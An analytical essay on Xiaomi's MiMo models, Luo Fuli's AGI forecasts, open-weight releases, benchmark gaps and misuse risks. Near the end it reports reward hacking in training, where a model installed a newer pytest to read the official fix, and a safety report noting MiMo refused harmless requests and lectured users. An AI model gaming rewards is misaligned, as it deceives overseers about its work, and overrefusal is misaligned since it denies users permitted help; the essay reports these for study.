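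MiMo-Embodied also relies on other systems for movement. It identifies where to grip a cup, and another system has to move the arm. The team left models that produce actions directly for later work. Xiaomi's models for robots, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, U0 and 1, have a separate name from the MiMo series. According to a summary of Xiaomi's 2025 results on the investor site Futu, the company's humanoid robots worked on their own in a car factory for three hours with a 90 percent success rate, but the summary doesn't name the task. One failure in ten would be a lot on an assembly line, and a robot can learn a single repetitive job without a general model of the physical world.

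Most of what Xiaomi demonstrated with MiMo-V2-Omni was digital. Besides the dashcam footage and the podcast, the model interpreted a film clip, shopped for a phone on a Chinese retail site, and made a short advertisement for itself and posted it on TikTok. Xiaomi's plans include processing live video and acting through robot hands. Its announcement still repeats Luo's thesis almost word for word: "We believe the path to general intelligence runs through the real world."

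### Did Luo change course in 2026?

Luo's forecasts became much bolder in the spring. In March Luo reportedly said that AI had already reached AGI by a definition Luo had once used. In the April forecast, Luo put AI only 20 percent of the way to AGI. The two statements are compatible if Luo had adopted a harder definition by then and the 20 percent measures progress towards it.

The Standard adds that Luo expected to reach 60 or 70 percent by the end of 2026. That means a gain of 40 to 50 points in eight months and only 30 to 40 in the next sixteen, so Luo seems to have expected the last part to be the slowest. The end of 2026 is near, but nobody can check the forecast without a stated end point.

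The April figures come from a three-and-a-half-hour podcast interview with Zhang Xiaojun. The interview's title, as listed in traeai's *对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026), mentions agents, post-training, chip allocation and equality within the team, but not the physical world. According to *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, a short and apparently machine-made summary, Luo doubts that agents need built-in sight and hearing, since they can call on other models for these, and expects AGI to come from agents that absorb human intelligence and then improve themselves. If that is accurate, it is a clear departure from the December talk, in which she listed perception among an agent's basic requirements. But the summary reduces hours of conversation to a few lines, so it is weak evidence of her views.

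Luo's remarks on 12 June, at the conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are better documented. Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. KrASIA's *Xiaomi's Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step* reports that Luo called it an interim model and attributed its progress in coding and agent tasks to continued scaling. Luo described three ingredients, parameters, computing power and data, none of which comes from the physical world. Luo guessed that the model had several times as many parameters as the strongest open models, and thought it had also needed a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning and for reasoning during use. All the text on the internet may come to 40 to 80 trillion distinct tokens, Luo said, and developers were now adding material that people and agents produce together.

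Luo then turned to self-improvement and said that leading models could already plan experiments, choose sensible measures and check their own results. They were still worse than top researchers at proposing hypotheses worth testing and knowing when to give up on an unproductive line of research. Better models and better systems around them were gradually closing this gap. Luo's example of what models lacked had changed from gravity in December to research judgement in June.

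KrASIA also reports Luo's answer to whether AI would first remake the digital world or learn from the physical one. Luo said language models and world models were advancing in parallel, but language models were moving faster for now, and world models still lacked a highly efficient model for vision. Researchers would first have to find an efficient architecture for generating predictions, then build an agent system around it that could handle complex real tasks, and then scale up the system. Luo thought language models would probably provide the example to follow.

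This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about reverse evolution. If language models are likely to clarify how to build world models, then starting with language was a reasonable choice, or at least a lucky one. This view fits much better with Luo's November post, which described intelligence moving "from language to the physical world".

Zhu Jun, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University, replied to Luo in June that scaling also helps models learn physical laws. If Zhu is right, the gap Luo described in December may be partly due to limited model size and data, and developers could narrow it without a new kind of model. That would make Luo's timetable easier to meet, but it would also make the physical model less of a separate step toward AGI.

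Xiaomi kept to the December message. In March its president, Lu Weibing, told investors that joining AI with the physical world was the future of smart technology, and claimed that no other company had put physical AI into both people's cars and their homes, according to Zhitong's *Lu Weibing* (2026). Xiaomi's April models suggest a more even split, with language ahead but substantial computing power also going to multimodal work. The larger model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, uses 42 billion parameters per token and was trained on 27 trillion tokens. The smaller, which The Standard singles out as the multimodal one, uses 15 billion and was trained on 48 trillion. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of these two numbers, so Xiaomi used about 1.6 times as much on the larger model.

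Luo's goal seems to have stayed the same, while the expected route to it changed in substance. In December Luo saw the lack of a physical model as the main obstacle to AGI. By June Luo expected the fastest progress from language models that improve themselves in the digital world, with physical understanding to follow. Luo's two-year forecast runs out in the spring of 2028, which leaves little time to find an efficient architecture for vision, build agents around it and scale it up. Either AGI as Luo now defines it doesn't need a full physical model or, as the June remarks suggest, Luo is counting on self-improving language models to help build one quickly.

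## Why does Xiaomi release open weights, and does the argument hold?

Luo ended the December talk with two claims about open models. The first was that open source is "the only way to achieve the popularization of AGI" and to "ensure the co-evolution of all human wisdom", as Wallstreetcn translated it. The second was that Chinese open models had cut their lag behind the best closed ones from at least three years in 2020 to a few months. The first claim depends on the second, because giving away a model that is years out of date does little to spread AGI.

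### The company's reasons

Xiaomi, which sells phones and cars, may have its own reasons to give a model away, but it has said little about them. Its release note for MiMo-V2-Flash says it published the weights and the code for running them "to foster open-source engagement", which hardly explains the decision. Xiaomi also let developers use the model free for a limited time, and when it opened its next generation in April 2026, it added another free-use offer, the Orbit 100 trillion token plan. Both offers suggest that it wanted developers to get used to MiMo.

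Hiring is another plausible motive, though nobody at Xiaomi seems to have linked it to open weights. Lu Weibing, the company's president, said in early December 2025 that Xiaomi "craves and respects top talent", but he was responding to Luo's arrival. DIGITIMES reports that Xiaomi plans to put MiMo into its cars, phones and home products, which is a reason to build a model rather than to publish it. Luo told the audience that Xiaomi's advantage lay in its research culture and in turning models into products, not in computing power or data. If that is right, Xiaomi loses less by publishing a model than would a company that makes its money selling access to one.

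Xiaomi gave its most specific reason in September 2026, in *MiMo-V2.6*, the technical report on its newest models. It wrote that it was publishing training tools so that other researchers could reproduce and extend large-scale reinforcement learning, with self-improving AI as the long-term goal.

### What Xiaomi has published

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry, last updated in March 2026, confirms that Xiaomi published the weights of both the base model and the finished one. But Xiaomi described its training data only in general terms, and the entry lists no training code.

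In March 2026, three months after the talk, Xiaomi released a better model, MiMo-V2-Pro, without weights. At launch, customers could use it only through Xiaomi's own service. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its Intelligence Index, against 41 for MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi had first tested the model anonymously as "Hunter Alpha" on OpenRouter, a site that sells access to many companies' models. Users sent and received more than a trillion tokens, and many guessed that the model was DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice*. Luo wrote on X that Xiaomi would release an open variant "when the models are stable enough to deserve it".

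Launching V2-Pro without open weights was awkward for Luo, who had just called openness the only way, but the delay was short. Xiaomi began a public test of MiMo-V2.5 on 23 April and published its weights under the MIT licence before the end of the month, about six weeks after V2-Pro launched. The larger version, V2.5-Pro, is about the same size as V2-Pro. Xiaomi seems never to have released the weights of V2-Pro itself. In September, its *MiMo-V2.6* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed collections for V2-Flash, V2.5 and V2.6 but none for V2-Pro. Luo had promised only a variant, so releasing V2.5-Pro arguably kept that promise.

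Besides releasing the weights of MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi showed the reinforcement learning of both new models live on a public web page in the days before the release. The page included scores, timings and running costs taken directly from the training logs (TechNode, *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs*, 2026). Luo said the team had spent nearly six months studying how far this kind of training could scale.

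Each model went through 30 training steps. In each step it attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times, which makes 25,088 attempts per step and about 750,000 in all. The algorithm compares the 16 attempts at a task with one another. In its simplest form, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over the group. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi normally discards the group. For coding tasks it also paid for a second model to compare the successful solutions and favour the cleaner ones.

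The run took less than six days and cost about $2.62 million for the larger model, V2.6-Pro, or roughly $3.50 per attempt, and about $850,000 for the smaller V2.6-Flash. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent during the run and V2.6-Flash from 48.7 to 65.7 percent. These costs exclude the earlier training, which for V2.6-Pro included 30 trillion tokens of text, images and sound.

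Luo called it probably the largest single reinforcement-learning run in the open-source world, and Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, praised it as one of the coolest public resources of its kind, according to 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an enthusiastic article on a Chinese technology site. Xiaomi also released its training software, about 7,000 training tasks with the means to score them, and a small 9-billion-parameter model. The data for the earlier training remains private, so V2.6 is still not open source by the strict definition. But Xiaomi's practice has moved closer to what Luo said since the talk.

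TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that V2.6-Pro had reached first place among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, with 46 points against 53 for the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since March, so the 46 can't be compared with V2-Pro's 49. V2.6-Pro was still first among open models on 20 October, according to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026). Two weeks later another Chinese company, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open models by early December.

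### Is openness the only way?

If "popularization" means that many people use AI, Luo's "only" is wrong. TechNode reported that ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026. None of those users needed a copy of the weights. Xiaomi's own V2-Pro was popular on OpenRouter before anyone outside the company knew who had made it.

Few people could run a large open model themselves. MiMo-V2-Flash needs 309 gigabytes of memory, nearly ten times what a top gaming graphics card has. Xiaomi has since trained V2.6 to work with most parameters stored in half a byte instead of a whole one. That reduces V2.6-Flash to roughly 155 gigabytes and V2.6-Pro to about 510, still far too much for an ordinary computer. The 9-billion-parameter model would fit on a good laptop, but it scores 37.1 percent on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 89.9 percent for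 V2.6-Pro.

The first beneficiaries are therefore companies with their own servers and firms that run models for others. When Xiaomi released V2.5-Pro's weights, the model already worked on chips from seven suppliers, including Amazon, AMD, Alibaba and Baidu, according to The Standard. Most people will use an open model through somebody else's service, as they do with a closed one. But many firms can offer the same open model, so it is hard for any of them to charge much more than it costs to run.

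Open weights also give users privacy and control that a closed service can't. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page warned users that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. A hospital that runs V2.6 on its own servers can keep its patients' records in the building. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, noted that some businesses face restrictions on using servers in China, and they can run the model elsewhere. People who download the weights can also retrain the model for a special purpose, or inspect it in ways that VentureBeat noted were impossible with V2-Pro. They can keep using the model even if a company closes its service, raises its price or blocks their country.

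People use some of these powers more than others. In April 2026, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page on Hugging Face showed about 442,000 downloads for the finished model and 130 for the base model, which is the better starting point for extensive retraining. The figures suggest that most users wanted a working model rather than a base for building a new one, although downloads count computers more than people, and developers can also retrain the finished model.

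Luo's hope that human wisdom will "co-evolve" has better support. Xiaomi made its small model by training Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B on answers and actions produced by MiMo. Its score on the programming test SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0 to 44.6 percent, and other developers can now build on the new model. Xiaomi also took its method of comparing attempts in groups from DeepSeek and a technique for pausing and resuming long attempts from Moonshot, but it learned both from published papers, which didn't require access to the weights. Openness speeds up shared progress, but publishing research without the model achieves part of the same benefit.

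So Luo is right if spreading AGI means letting people keep, inspect and change it without permission, but then the claim is nearly a tautology, since publishing the weights gives people those powers. The claim also assumes that whoever builds AGI will publish it. Xiaomi held back its best model for six weeks when only a few points on an index were at stake, and a company that had just built AGI would have far more to lose by giving it away.

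### How far behind are open models?

Luo's figure for 2020 probably means that China needed at least three years to catch up. It can't mean that Chinese open models in 2020 resembled the world's best from 2017, because Google researchers only published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, that year.

The claim of "a few months" is easier to test. One way to turn scores into time is

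$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{u : C(u) \ge O(t)\}$$

where $O(t)$ is the best open model's score on date $t$ and $C(u)$ is the best closed model's score on an earlier date $u$. If the best open model scores 46 in September and a closed model first scored 46 in June, the lag is three months. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open model was about six months behind. A year after the talk, then, Luo's estimate for China still holds on general tests.

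The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Xiaomi's results show a similar pattern. The table gives percentages from *MiMo-V2.6*, with the best score among three closed models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

| Test | V2.5-Pro (April 2026) | V2.6-Pro (September 2026) | Best closed |
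|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office software) | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| DeepSWE (long programming jobs) | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 1.5 | 34.9 | 49.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws) | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym (turning flaws into attacks) | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an attack) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

V2.6-Pro was ahead in automating office software and almost level in programming, but well behind in exploiting software flaws. The closed models in the table were also not the newest. 新智元 reported that by late September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis index with about 53 points each. Public comparisons also cannot include models that companies have built but not released.

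A small gap doesn't mean China is about to take the lead. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba put China's chance of leading the next paradigm at no more than 20 percent, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). Several other leading figures there were similarly cautious. They argued that American companies spend more of their computing power on risky research, while Chinese companies need most of theirs to deliver products. Yao Shunyu of Tencent added that China is very good at catching up once someone has shown an approach works.

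These forecasts fit Luo's claim well, because a country that quickly copies each breakthrough can stay three months behind for years without leading. That may be good enough for spreading AGI, since the public would get an open version soon after the first closed one. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, as Luo expects, much more could happen in three months than does now.

### The misuse objection

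Xiaomi can't withdraw weights it has published, which protects criminals as well as users. A company can ban people who misuse its closed model, or change the model. Xiaomi can do neither after publishing the weights, and anyone with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The MIT licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and criminals would ignore such a restriction anyway.

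Some of this misuse is already happening. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were of familiar kinds, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

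Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before release by removing material on cyberattacks from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Most of the skill evidently came from other training, probably in programming, so removing the obviously dangerous material helps only a little.

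Xiaomi instead taught the skill directly. Cybersecurity made up 4 percent of V2.6's reinforcement-learning tasks, or about 30,000 attempts for each model. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to construct an input that made the program crash in the way described. A simple rule then checked the type and location of the crash. Xiaomi calls this a "foundational offensive-security skill". It published about 1,000 such tasks for others to train on, and in its own experiment, training on them raised the small model's score on an in-house cybersecurity test from 31.3 to 47.0 percent.

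V2.6-Pro's large gains over V2.5-Pro in cybersecurity can't all come from that 4 percent, because the model improved about as much in programming and office work. The training also has a legitimate use, since programmers usually have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. Open weights let a company test its private code without sending it to anyone, and defenders with little money gain the most from a cheap model.

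The best reply to the objection is that keeping V2.6 closed would have changed little, because attackers already had other open models and stolen access to closed ones, and some of these were better at exploiting flaws. This is a good defence of releasing V2.6, but it supports Luo's general claim much less well, because it holds only while open models trail closed ones and ordinary security can stop the attacks they make possible. Luo wants developers to publish AGI. A system that can do most intellectual work could probably find new kinds of attack as well as speed up old ones, and nobody could recall it if it proved more dangerous than its developers expected.

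### Safety testing at Xiaomi

Xiaomi does train its models to refuse some requests. As with V2-Flash, safety was one of the subjects for V2.5-Pro's specialist teacher models, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* model page. Xiaomi also tested MiMo and unnamed rival models on 500 scenarios, covering subjects such as self-harm, drugs and fraud, and published the results in its 2025 *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*. MiMo did best, but still broke the safety rules 15.2 percent of the time, against 25.5 percent for one rival. It also obstructed users more than the others, for instance by lecturing them or refusing harmless requests, so some of its advantage may have come from being more cautious in general.

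The test has serious limits. Xiaomi doesn't say which version of MiMo it used, and it mentions two rival models in one sentence but four models in total in the next. All the models failed when a user asked how a criminal might turn an anti-phishing browser extension into a phishing tool. Xiaomi also admits that the models had trouble recognising malicious intent in requests about software vulnerabilities, the field in which V2.6 later improved so much. The team tested the models only as published, whereas the misuse objection is mainly about what people can do after altering them.

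In the V2.6 report, Xiaomi pays far more attention to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. In one case, the model had to fix a bug in a program called pytest, and it installed a newer version to read the official fix. Xiaomi blocked such routes, used a separate agent to search for more, and set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent throughout the final run. This is real alignment work, but it doesn't address misuse, since a model that never cheats on tests can still write a working attack for a criminal.

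Press accounts of the talk and of Luo's later posts on V2-Pro and V2.6 include no comments by Luo on misuse or alignment. The V2.6 report has no section on misuse and no test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than an omission at a product launch, because the report is a long technical document about a model that Xiaomi had trained to trigger software flaws and was about to give away. Xiaomi may have run such tests privately, but anyone deciding whether the release was safe has only the 2025 results.
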